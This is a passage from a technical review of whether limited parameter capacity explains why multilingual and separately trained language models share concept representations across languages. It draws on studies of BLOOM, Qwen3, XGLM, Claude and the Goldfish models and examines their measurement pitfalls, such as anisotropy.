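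Measured alignment can also rise because the model learns better concepts. Suppose that the true correlation between the Spanish and Hindi lists is 0.8, but half the variation in each list is noise because the neurons are still poor detectors. The measured correlation is then only 0.4. If further training reduces the noise to a tenth of the variation, the measured correlation rises to 0.72, although the languages share no more than before. Less noise can't explain why the steered model switched from Spanish to English, so sharing probably did increase. But because noise also affects the correlation, the size of its rise doesn't measure compression.

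The timing doesn't clearly support the hypothesis either. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would let BLOOM-560M memorize about 2 billion bits. BigScience trained the model on about 350 billion tokens in roughly 600,000 steps, so it had seen almost 600 million tokens by step 1,000. Memorizing four bits per token would already have filled its capacity. The model therefore lacked the capacity to memorize its training text almost from the start, including the period when its representations of different languages were mostly separate. This shortage could still have caused the later merging if training takes a long time to find a shared solution, but then the time needed to find it would determine when sharing appears.

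Riemenschneider and Frank saw the same trends in the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, which is almost 13 times the size of the smaller model, so the pattern isn't limited to small models. If limited capacity caused sharing, we would expect sharing to come later or remain weaker in the larger model, but they did not test this.

### Two Claude models

Lindsey and colleagues compared sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku with sharing in a smaller model. They collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph, they recorded every feature active anywhere in it. They calculated the overlap for each pair of languages at each layer by dividing the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features, as Brinkmann and colleagues did.

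If an English paragraph and its Chinese translation each activate 1,000 features, and 400 of these are active in both, the overlap is 400 out of 1,600 distinct features, or 25%. For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

The overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers, as with the concept neurons in BLOOM. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Since the languages in these pairs don't share a writing system, the larger model probably shares more concepts and doesn't just make more use of similar spelling.

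But the models may differ in more than size. Anthropic has not published their parameter counts or training data, so a difference in the amount or mixture of text could explain the result. Anthropic also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further to hold conversations, and such training can change how much a model shares concepts across languages.

The difference could also come from the measuring tool, because researchers have to train a separate dictionary of features for each model. A larger dictionary might reduce the measured overlap by splitting one broad feature for "large" into a narrower one for each language. The overlap might also increase if a more accurate dictionary finds shared features that a cruder one misses.

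Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to the measurements and found that overlap also increases with paragraph length. Because this could have come from irrelevant features accumulating, they compared the overlap between English and French in the first and last sentences of paragraphs. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and less when they were unrelated. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude, in work they call preliminary, that the model builds up a richer understanding as it reads. A more capable model might therefore have a higher overlap because it understands the text better, regardless of its capacity.

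The comparison is still some evidence against the claim that sharing requires limited capacity, since the larger model showed no sign of separating its languages. But we can't attribute the increase in sharing to the number of parameters, because there are only two models and they may differ in many other ways.

### How the geometry of activations can mislead

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covered 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. It applied four measures of sharing to the models' activations on 1,012 sentences in ten languages. The measures often disagreed, which affects what we can conclude about model size.

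One reason is anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activation vectors to point in similar directions. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though their second entries are opposite. If the first entry is nearly the same for every text and the second holds the meaning, texts with opposite meanings look almost identical when compared by cosine. In the models that Holmström and colleagues tested, random pairs of vectors had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers with the most sharing.

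Anisotropy is especially misleading for a measure called λ. The calculation keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the vectors, then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's tokens in the remaining space. λ is the proportion of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high value seems to show that the languages have merged.

In every model with a high λ, however, only two of the 1,024 to 5,120 directions remained at the layer where λ peaked. A classifier restricted to these two directions identified the language barely better than chance, while one restricted to the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The languages had therefore not merged, since the directions that λ leaves out still distinguished them.

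The opposite error occurred with XGLM, a family of multilingual models from Meta. Its vectors vary in thousands of directions, and its λ was close to zero, like that of OPT, a family trained mostly on English. Yet XGLM was much better at applying what it had learned in English to other languages. When Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages, XGLM with 4.5 billion parameters averaged .55, compared with .41 for OPT with 6.7 billion.

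Holmström and colleagues' probes identified the language at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model, including BLOOM-560M, when they could use all directions. These probes had only ten languages to distinguish and about ten times as many training sentences per language as Riemenschneider and Frank's. The 57% that Riemenschneider and Frank found may therefore mean that language became harder to detect from a few examples, not that the model had discarded it.

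### Measuring sharing by neighbours

Holmström and colleagues prefer a measure called interlingual local overlap, which uses all the directions. They take 10,000 tokens from each language and find the five nearest neighbours of each token, based on the cosine between vectors. The measure combines two proportions:

- the proportion of a language's tokens that have at least three other languages among their five neighbours (B)
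- the proportion of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of its tokens (R)

overlap = 2 × B × R / (B + R)

With 10,000 tokens per language, R is probably close to 1. An overlap of .40 then means that about a quarter of the tokens have neighbours in three or more other languages.

Anisotropy has little effect on neighbourhood overlap, because the measure depends on which vectors are closest, not on how similar they are in absolute terms. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the average vector from all the others, no model's overlap changed by more than .010. Overlap predicted transfer best, with a rank correlation of .90 across the 21 models, compared with .84 for the average correlation of each neuron's activations across translated sentences, .52 for λ and .14 for centered kernel alignment. Only overlap still predicted transfer among models of the same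 family.

This doesn't prove that neighbourhood overlap measures shared concepts. Holmström and colleagues note that transfer may depend on how closely the languages mix, so the measure could predict transfer well for that reason. Names, numerals and punctuation can also be close neighbours across languages. All four measures correlated somewhat with how much vocabulary the languages shared.

### Neighbourhood overlap and model size

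The table gives the highest overlap at any layer for each model.

| Family | Parameters | Overlap, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B | .25, .30, .32, .36, .40 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | .35, .54, .59, .63, .66 |
| XGLM | 564M, 1.7B, 2.9B, 4.5B, 7.5B | .26, .35, .39, .44, .24 |
| OPT | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | .09, .10, .11, .13, .15 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | .70 |

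BLOOM offers the best test of capacity, because BigScience trained all five sizes on about the same amount of text from the same collection. Overlap rose with each increase in model size, but it should have fallen if sharing required a shortage of parameters. With R = 1, the proportion of tokens with neighbours in at least three other languages rose from 14% to 25%.

All of these models had far too little capacity to memorize their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the largest BLOOM could memorize only about 0.07 bits per token. The comparison therefore can't show what a model would do if it had enough parameters to represent each language separately. But the largest model had almost 13 times the smallest model's capacity for the same text, and sharing increased with capacity.

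Some of the increase may come from the choice of test languages. BigScience did not select four of the ten languages in the comparison (German, Japanese, Russian and Turkish) for BLOOM's training collection. The larger BLOOM models improved unusually much in these four, probably by learning from stray passages in the collection. From the smallest model to the largest, perplexity fell from 167 to 36 in German, but only from 30 to 17 in French. If the smallest model has learned very little German, its German tokens can't be close to their French counterparts, however much it shares between the languages it has learned.

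XGLM is an exception, since its largest model, with 7.5 billion parameters, had the lowest overlap in the family. The shortage account predicts a decline with size, but XGLM's models also differ in design. The largest has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional vectors, while the 4.5-billion-parameter model has 48 layers and 2,048-dimensional vectors. The largest model also had the best average transfer score in the family, about .60, and its overlap rose by .29 after fine-tuning on English reading comprehension. Brief fine-tuning in one language is unlikely to have created that much common structure from nothing, so the original model may have shared more across languages than its overlap indicated.

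A comparison between model families gives the shortage account more support. Qwen3-0.6B is almost the same size as BLOOM-560M but had an overlap of .35, compared with .25. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, roughly a hundred times as much text as BigScience used for BLOOM. This put more pressure on Qwen3-0.6B's capacity, and it shared more across languages. However, more text also gives a model more opportunity to learn what languages have in common. Within the Qwen3 family, overlap increased with size, which a shortage of capacity doesn't explain.

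SmolLM3 had the highest overlap of all, although Hugging Face focused on six languages and only about 12% of the model's web text was multilingual. If the number of languages competing for parameters were the main influence on sharing, SmolLM3 should have shared less than a Qwen3 model of similar size. But SmolLM3 differs from Qwen3 in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

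### A threshold that training can move

Holmström and colleagues also report a "capacity threshold" for sharing in BLOOM between 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters. In the larger model, λ rose from .13 to .79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In BLOOM-560M, it never rose above .26. On this evidence, a model may need a minimum size before it can share concepts across languages, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that limited capacity causes sharing.

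But anisotropy distorts λ more than it distorts the other measures. In the table above, neighbourhood overlap increases gradually with size, with no jump between these two models. The threshold may also depend on the rule that λ keeps 98% of the variation. BLOOM-560M needs 20 directions to reach 98%, while the 1.1-billion-parameter model needs two. With a 90% rule, both need two.

Another reason for caution is that λ was already high at step 1,000 in the models with 3 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. This more likely reflects the shape of the vectors than shared meaning, because BLOOM-560M could produce little but punctuation after 1,000 steps, and the larger models had probably not learned many concepts by then either. If the high λ did reflect shared meaning, it would contradict the shortage account, because the models with the most capacity would have shared concepts earliest.

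Holmström and colleagues attribute the threshold to BLOOM's design rather than to a particular number of parameters, because Qwen3-0.6B is only slightly larger than BLOOM-560M and had a λ of .92. But the two model families also differ in their training data, so the design may not be the cause.

Further training removed the threshold. BLOOMZ-560M is the same model after instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out tasks described in words. After tuning, λ rose from .21 to .84 and neighbourhood overlap rose from .25 to .37. The number of parameters did not change, so the original model's low λ was not due to having too few parameters.

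Instruction tuning raised overlap by between .09 and .15 in BLOOM models of every size, so the smallest model looks like a special case only in how its λ changed. When Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM-560M on fewer than 10,000 commonsense questions, all in English, its λ rose by .27. That little additional text can hardly have made the shortage of capacity much worse, so training must be able to increase these measures in other ways.

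### Does BLOOM-560M share concepts?

Riemenschneider and Frank found growing alignment between languages in BLOOM-560M, while Holmström and colleagues write that their metrics "never indicate multilingual sharing" in the same model. The two studies measured different things, which explains most of this conflict.

Riemenschneider and Frank looked for the neurons that best detect a concept and asked whether they were the same in different languages. Neighbourhood overlap and λ compare whole vectors, and a strong language component can keep those vectors apart even if the model uses the same neurons for "earthquake" in French and Spanish. Even by this neuron-level measure, about five-sixths of the best neurons for each concept were not shared between a given pair of languages, so the results of both studies are consistent with a large amount of separate processing.

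The two studies also tested different languages. Riemenschneider and Frank used languages from BLOOM's training data, whereas four of the ten languages in the other study were missing from it.

Some of the measurements by Holmström and colleagues are consistent with sharing. BLOOM-560M's overlap of .25 is low for a multilingual model but well above the .15 of the largest OPT model. Centered kernel alignment and the average correlation between neurons also showed substantial similarity in the middle layers from the earliest checkpoints. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to anisotropy, but that explanation is less convincing for the correlation between neurons because, as they explain, a common offset in the vectors doesn't affect this measure. However, BLOOM-560M's average correlation was only .38, barely above the .35 of the largest OPT model, so it isn't strong evidence of sharing.

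Holmström and colleagues found that the published BLOOM-560M files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 are identical, and excluded both because they couldn't tell which label was correct. Riemenschneider and Frank's Spanish texts came from the step 10,000 file. If that file had contained the model from step 500,000, it should have written mostly in English, as the model from step 400,000 did. It didn't, so the step 10,000 label is probably correct.

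The most plausible reading is that BLOOM-560M shares some of its concept neurons across languages but still separates the languages strongly in other ways. It shares less than larger BLOOM models by most measures.

### Different mixtures at the same size

If training data determines whether a model shares concepts across languages, changing the mixture of languages should change the amount of sharing even when the number of parameters stays the same. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, using English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up between 90% and 20% of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages divided the rest equally. They also trained a model without any English.

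They used the same kind of transcoder as Lindsey and colleagues, but trained it on equal amounts of activations from each language. This avoids the bias towards English that may have affected the autoencoders used by Brinkmann and colleagues. For each feature, they took the 100 passages that activated it most strongly and counted how many came from each language. If p₁ to p₅ are the proportions for the five languages, the feature's multilingual score is

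H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature scores 1 if it responds equally to all five languages, 0.43 if it responds equally to only two, and 0 if it responds to only one. Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

In every mixture, the average was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Models therefore don't need English, or any other dominant language, to connect the others. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that sharing in the middle layers is a property of the architecture. But they tested only one type of architecture, and all their languages had much structure in common, so their results fit the common-structure account just as well.

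As the proportion of English in the mixture grew, the overlap between other languages' features and those for English rose from 77% to 84%. Schäfer and colleagues also found more sharing between cloned languages when one clone dominated, but their effect was much larger. Unlike the clones, real languages have some vocabulary in common, which may help a model find a shared solution even from an equal mixture.

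Harrasse and colleagues also found a few features in the last layers that were active on at least half of a language's tokens. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the second language much more likely. Lindsey and colleagues switched the answer to the "small" question into another language by replacing the features that identify the language, without changing the concept. These experiments support the idea that a model can use the same features for a concept across languages while other components represent the language, as BLOOM-560M may do.

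The rise in the middle layers did not appear in smaller models with 4 layers and about 69 million parameters, where every layer had a similar score. Harrasse and colleagues take this to suggest that the rise requires a minimum model size. Depth is at least as plausible an explanation, because four layers leave little room for separate stages that process input words, concepts and output words. K and colleagues also found that depth mattered more than the number of parameters for transfer. The smaller models were trained only on translated children's stories, which could also explain the difference. They may still share features across languages, because the flat pattern concerns where the multilingual features are, not how many there are.

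### A minimum size and a shortage of capacity

If languages can share concepts only above a minimum model size, a model below that size keeps its languages separate because it can't learn a common representation. But if limited capacity causes sharing, the same model should be among the first to merge its languages. Both could be true at different sizes, with sharing first rising and then falling as models grow.

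In released models, the rise in overlap is clearer than the fall. The smallest BLOOM, Qwen3 and OPT models had the lowest overlap in their families, as we would expect if small models have difficulty learning shared concepts. But sharing does not begin at a fixed number of parameters, since Qwen3-0.6B had more overlap than BLOOM models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Sharing probably depends on both how many parameters a model has and how well its training allows it to use them.

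The results count most strongly against the claim that a shortage of capacity is enough to produce extensive sharing. BLOOM-560M had the least capacity in its family for the same text, yet it shared the least. The results also count against the claim that a shortage is necessary, which predicts less sharing in larger models, because BLOOM did not show this pattern. They do not refute this second claim, however, because all the models had far too few parameters to memorize their training text.

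Limited capacity may still play a smaller role in sharing. Larger models learn better concepts from the same text, which may increase sharing by more than the extra capacity reduces it. Researchers could test for this by comparing the finished 560-million-parameter BLOOM model with an early checkpoint of a larger BLOOM model that has the same loss. Less overlap between languages in the larger model would be some evidence that limited capacity encourages sharing.

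So far, the evidence best fits the prediction that sharing holds steady or grows as models improve, as we would expect if common structure across languages is enough to produce sharing. Instruction tuning and fine-tuning changed the measurements of sharing without changing the number of parameters, which also supports the view that sharing depends on the course of training.

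## Models trained separately on one language each

A multilingual model has to fit several languages into one set of parameters, so competition for capacity could always explain why it shares concepts across them. A model trained on one language has no such competition. If a model trained only on Finnish and another trained only on Korean have matching representations, competition between languages can't be the cause.

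### Separate BERT models

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. They then looked for an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that would turn one model's vectors into another's. Such a map doesn't change the vectors' lengths or the angles between them. After they fitted it on 10,000 translated sentences, the mapped vector of a new sentence was often closest to the vector of its translation.

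The rotated vectors were also good enough for language tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a grammatical parser on the English model's activations, then gave it rotated activations from a model trained on another language. The parser did fairly well, though usually not as well as with a bilingual model. This gap was larger for recognizing names than for parsing.

They also compared the models with centered kernel alignment, which doesn't require fitting a rotation. For each model, it uses a table of how similar every sentence is to every other. The score is the cosine between the two tables after centering, so two models score 1 if they have the same pattern of similarities. On this measure, bilingual models were only slightly more similar across languages than separate models, so most of the similarity didn't depend on joint training. The difference was smaller for distant languages.

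### Nine languages in the Goldfish models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) extended this work to models that predict the next token. They used Goldfish, a family of small models that covers 350 languages, with one model per language. Their main tests used the models for English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. Each has 125 million parameters and was trained on 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted for how many bytes a language needs to express the same content. The models share a design but no parameters, vocabulary or training text.

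Nine languages make 36 pairs. For each pair, Zhou and colleagues gave the two models translations of the same sentences and calculated centered kernel alignment. As a control, they shuffled one side so that each sentence had the wrong partner. The averages for the last layer, on a standard set of translated sentences, were:

| Vectors compared | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with more weight on later words | 0.78 | 0.17 |
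| Sentences, with equal weight on all words | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Single words and their translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The pair-by-pair results in the paper's appendix average about 0.80 and 0.24 for the first row, which differs slightly from the figures in that row but leaves the gap nearly unchanged. Three other collections of translations gave similar gaps. Single words match much less closely than sentences, perhaps because two models can represent what a sentence is about similarly without representing each word in it similarly.

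Models of related languages matched better than models of distant ones. Across the 36 pairs, similarity had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the difference in grammar between the languages. Its correlation with the models' average loss was −0.43, so models that predicted their languages better also tended to match better. English matched Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic well above the shuffled level.

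Supposedly monolingual text often contains some foreign text, which could connect the languages. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each training collection. For the eight non-English languages in the main test, at most 0.1% of lines were confidently identifiable as English, which is too little to explain the match.

The models' common design doesn't explain the match either. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which different groups had developed for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. All ten pairs matched better than the shuffled control, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.18 for the control. However, the check for foreign text covered only the Goldfish collections, so it's less certain that each of these five models was trained on only one language.

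### From one model to another

Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation for each pair of Goldfish models, using about 4,000 translated sentences, and tested it on about 1,000 others. The rotation raised how often the closest vector in the other model belonged to the right translation from 0.2% to 88.7%. More flexible maps brought vectors nearer to their targets on average but matched them to the right translation less often, about 81% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because a rotation preserves angles and the flexible maps don't.

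A rotation can pick out the right sentence even when it misses much of the detail in the target vectors. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the error left after rotation in layer 8 was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. Most of this error was in directions where the target vectors vary little. The models therefore share the main directions of variation but differ in many smaller ones.

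Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model can use another's activations by moving them from the English model to the German model. The English model is given "The capital of France is", and the German model is given the same statement about another country, such as Japan. They then rotate the English model's activations at "France" and substitute them for the German model's activations at "Japan". If the rotated activations represent France in the German model, it should now give more probability to "Paris".

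The experiment covered 30 countries, which make 870 ordered pairs, and five receiving languages. The rotated activations made the new capital more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Activations from the receiving model itself, which give a rough upper limit, did so in 76% to 98% of cases. Random activations with realistic statistics did so about half the time, and unrotated English activations did so less than half the time.

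In the German model, the transplant raised the new capital's probability in 85% of cases. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the model's prediction to that capital, but their measure counts any increase, even from 1% to 2%. They also chose the transplant's starting layer separately for each language to get the best results. With a fixed starting layer, the German rate was 79.7%.

The same rotations worked for six other kinds of fact between English and German, with no further fitting. For example, the right continent became more likely in 53.3% of cases, compared with 5.3% for random activations. So the rotations carry some factual content that the receiving model can use, even though the researchers fitted them on whole sentences rather than facts.

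### Why separate models might agree

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues predicts this kind of match. Its capacity and simplicity arguments, described earlier, are reasons to expect large models to agree more than small ones. Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical example of what models might converge on.

In their idealized world, every event has exactly one description in each medium. A learner sees pairs of descriptions and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time. With enough data and a sufficiently well-behaved world, the best solution gives each description a vector f such that

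f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.1%. They occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, so the inner product of their vectors is log 10 plus the constant.

If we treat English and French as two such media, each event has one description in each language, so the probabilities are the same in both and the inner products match, apart from the constants. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation, which is roughly how the Goldfish models are related. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a similar result for models that learn by predicting representations instead of words. Their solutions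 are the same up to a rotation if the two media depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it.

Neither argument depends on a shortage of parameters. But real languages don't have exactly one description per event, and the Goldfish models learned to predict the next token, so these results only make the observed match less surprising. Huh and colleagues also expect a weaker match when one medium has information the other lacks.

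Recent criticism of the hypothesis concerns how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that centered kernel alignment gives positive scores even to unrelated vectors, and that these scores grow with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. Taking the best match among many layers raises them further. After correction for both effects, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* found the same pattern.

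This matters less for the 36 Goldfish pairs, because all nine models have the same number of dimensions and the shuffled control shows how high unrelated sentences score. It would matter for a claim that the match grows with model size.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models have more similar representations of which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection. The exact distances between items are much less similar. This resembles the Goldfish results, where the right sentence can be identified after the rotation but a large error remains.

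A harder problem is that a small test may detect only rough agreement. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item in an image model and a language model. On average, the two models shared 13.5% of these neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. If a small collection has only one other picture of a car, it will probably be a car's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the image model and a car of the same make in the language model.

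Two languages probably have more in common than text and images do. Pairs of models for the same medium still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections. But Zhou and colleagues used only a few thousand sentences per pair. When they enlarged the set of candidate translations about fivefold, the rotation's success rate fell from 88.7% to 77.5%. We don't know how far it would fall with millions of candidates.

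### Matching geometry and shared features

Even a perfect match between separate models would not mean that they share a feature. Suppose that one model represents size along its first axis and temperature along its second, and another model does the reverse. The distances between sentences are the same in both models, and swapping the axes converts one model's vectors into the other's. But a detector for "large" from the first model would respond to heat in the second.

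Centered kernel alignment ignores this difference by design. If the rows of X are one model's sentence vectors and W is a rotation, the other model's vectors might be XW. Its table of inner products is then

(XW)(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because WWᵀ is the identity. The tables are equal and the score is 1, even if no direction has the same meaning in both models.

Nothing in training makes separate models use the same directions, even for the same language. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of how a second language affects a model's English, has to remove arbitrary rotations before comparing the English representations of two separately trained models.

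Leaving out the rotation also leaves out a lot of information. For vectors with 768 entries, as in the Goldfish models, a rotation has about 295,000 free values, and Zhou and colleagues needed translations to find them. With the rotation, they could approximately compute one model's representations from another's. The theorem on natural latents is about this kind of translation between models. A multilingual model needs no rotation for a shared feature, because both languages already use the same direction.

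Representations can also have matching geometry but separate locations within one model. Gaber and colleagues found that the token vectors for two copies of English were arranged similarly overall, although matching tokens had unrelated vectors and facts hardly transferred. So the results for separate models don't explain shared features on their own, but they suggest that much of the common structure is available before two languages compete for parameters.

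### Compression within one language

A model trained on only one language may also be short of capacity. If it can't memorize all its text, it has to learn regularities, and the regularities in German may resemble those in Hindi. Because each model sees only one language, competition between languages can't explain the models' matching geometry, but compression within each language could.

Zhou and colleagues report that the match grew with the amount of training text. More text gives a model more opportunity to learn, but also fills more of its capacity, so both explanations predict this. A rough calculation helps to separate them. It uses the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured:

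| Training text (megabytes) | Parameters (million) | Memory (million bits) | Memory per byte of text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 140 | 28 |
| 10 | 39 | 140 | 14 |
| 100 | 125 | 450 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 450 | 0.45 |

Ordinary compression programs can store English text in 2 to 3 bits per byte. By this estimate, only the models trained on 1,000 megabytes lacked the capacity to memorize their text. But the match was already better than the shuffled control in the smallest models, and it improved as the training text grew from 5 to 10 megabytes, when the models still had spare capacity. Better learning is a more plausible explanation for that improvement than a lack of capacity. Between 100 and 1,000 megabytes, either could explain the improvement.

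Zhou and colleagues also say that the match grows with model size, but their larger Goldfish models were trained on at least ten times as much text as the smaller ones. To test compression within a language, researchers would have to train single-language models of several sizes on the same text and correct the similarity scores for model width and depth.

The match may depend on what people write about as well as on the world itself. Separate collections of web text can cover the same news, films and products, and may include translations of the same originals. A check for foreign-language lines would not detect a German translation of an English article. Wu and colleagues trained bilingual models with the second language's text taken from the general web instead of Wikipedia. Accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, fell by an average of 1.4 points, and scores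 for recognizing names fell by 6.2. Using different sources therefore reduced transfer but left most of it in place. Shared sources would not support the capacity explanation, because languages in separate models don't compete for parameters, but they would weaken the inference that any learner would arrive at the same concepts whatever it reads.

### Why a joint model might use one location

Limited capacity may still explain why a joint model would put two matching structures in the same place. Wu and colleagues suggest that because representations of different languages have similar shapes, models can "reduce their capacity budget" by aligning texts with similar meanings.

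The Goldfish design gives a rough estimate of how many parameters languages could save by sharing layers. A model with 12 layers, 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens has about 85 million parameters in its layers and 39 million in its vocabulary table. Two separate models would have about 248 million parameters, while a joint model with one set of layers and two vocabulary tables would have about 164 million, or a third less. With nine languages, the saving would be about 61%. The rotation would add no parameters, because training could build it into each language's token vectors. These savings are upper limits, since the large errors left after rotation suggest that some of what each model learned is specific to its language.

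Training has to produce this arrangement without the translations that Zhou and colleagues used. It apparently did so in some of the bilingual BERTs that Wu and colleagues trained. These models had separate token and position vectors for each language, and their training never replaced a word in one language with a random word from the other, so the two languages shared little except the layers. After fine-tuning in English, the models scored 72.7% on XNLI in French, 63.6% in Russian and 60.8% in Chinese, where chance is 33.3%. Models that shared everything scored 73.6%, 68.7% and 68.3%.

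These models were far too small to memorize Wikipedia, so a shortage of capacity may have helped bring the languages together. But Wu and colleagues didn't vary the size of the shared network. Dufter and Schütze's BERT was probably short of capacity too, yet it fell close to chance after similar changes. When each language had its own first six of the eight layers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. If limited capacity causes sharing, giving each language more parameters of its own should reduce sharing, but two shared layers may also be too few to bring the languages together.

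A common location may also result from links in the training data. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, generated pairs of artificial languages from tree-shaped grammars. The two languages in a pair share rules for the upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, but have different rules for the lower levels, which stand for words and phrasing. In some experiments, the researchers also replaced a proportion ε of the phrases in each sentence with their translations.

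Models trained separately on the two languages developed similar geometry in their middle layers, and so did the two languages within a joint model. To test for common directions, the researchers trained a probe to read the shared meaning from one language and applied it to the other. Without sentences that mixed the two languages, the probe did poorly on the second language however much text the model had seen. With mixed sentences, it succeeded once the model had seen enough text. The amount required was proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the amount of mixing, so halving the mixing doubled the text needed. This is because the model learns which phrases correspond only from the mixed sentences.

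These models had plenty of spare capacity. The grammars have 16 symbols per level and four rules per symbol, so two copies take only about 6,000 bits to write down. The networks have 8 layers and 512 dimensions, or about 25 million parameters in a standard design. They still used the same directions for both languages when the data linked the languages, so limited capacity isn't necessary for sharing. Without links, they developed similar geometry for each language but in separate directions, so common structure wasn't enough to make them share directions.

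Mixed text also helped with real languages. When Wu and colleagues replaced some words in their training text with dictionary translations, accuracy in Chinese rose from 68.3% to 72.1% with the same network. Web text already contains some mixing, such as quotations, borrowed words and bilingual pages, which might give an ordinary multilingual model enough links to find a common location. Limited capacity could make the model rely on those links more, but Doshi and colleagues didn't test networks that were too small for two copies of the grammar.
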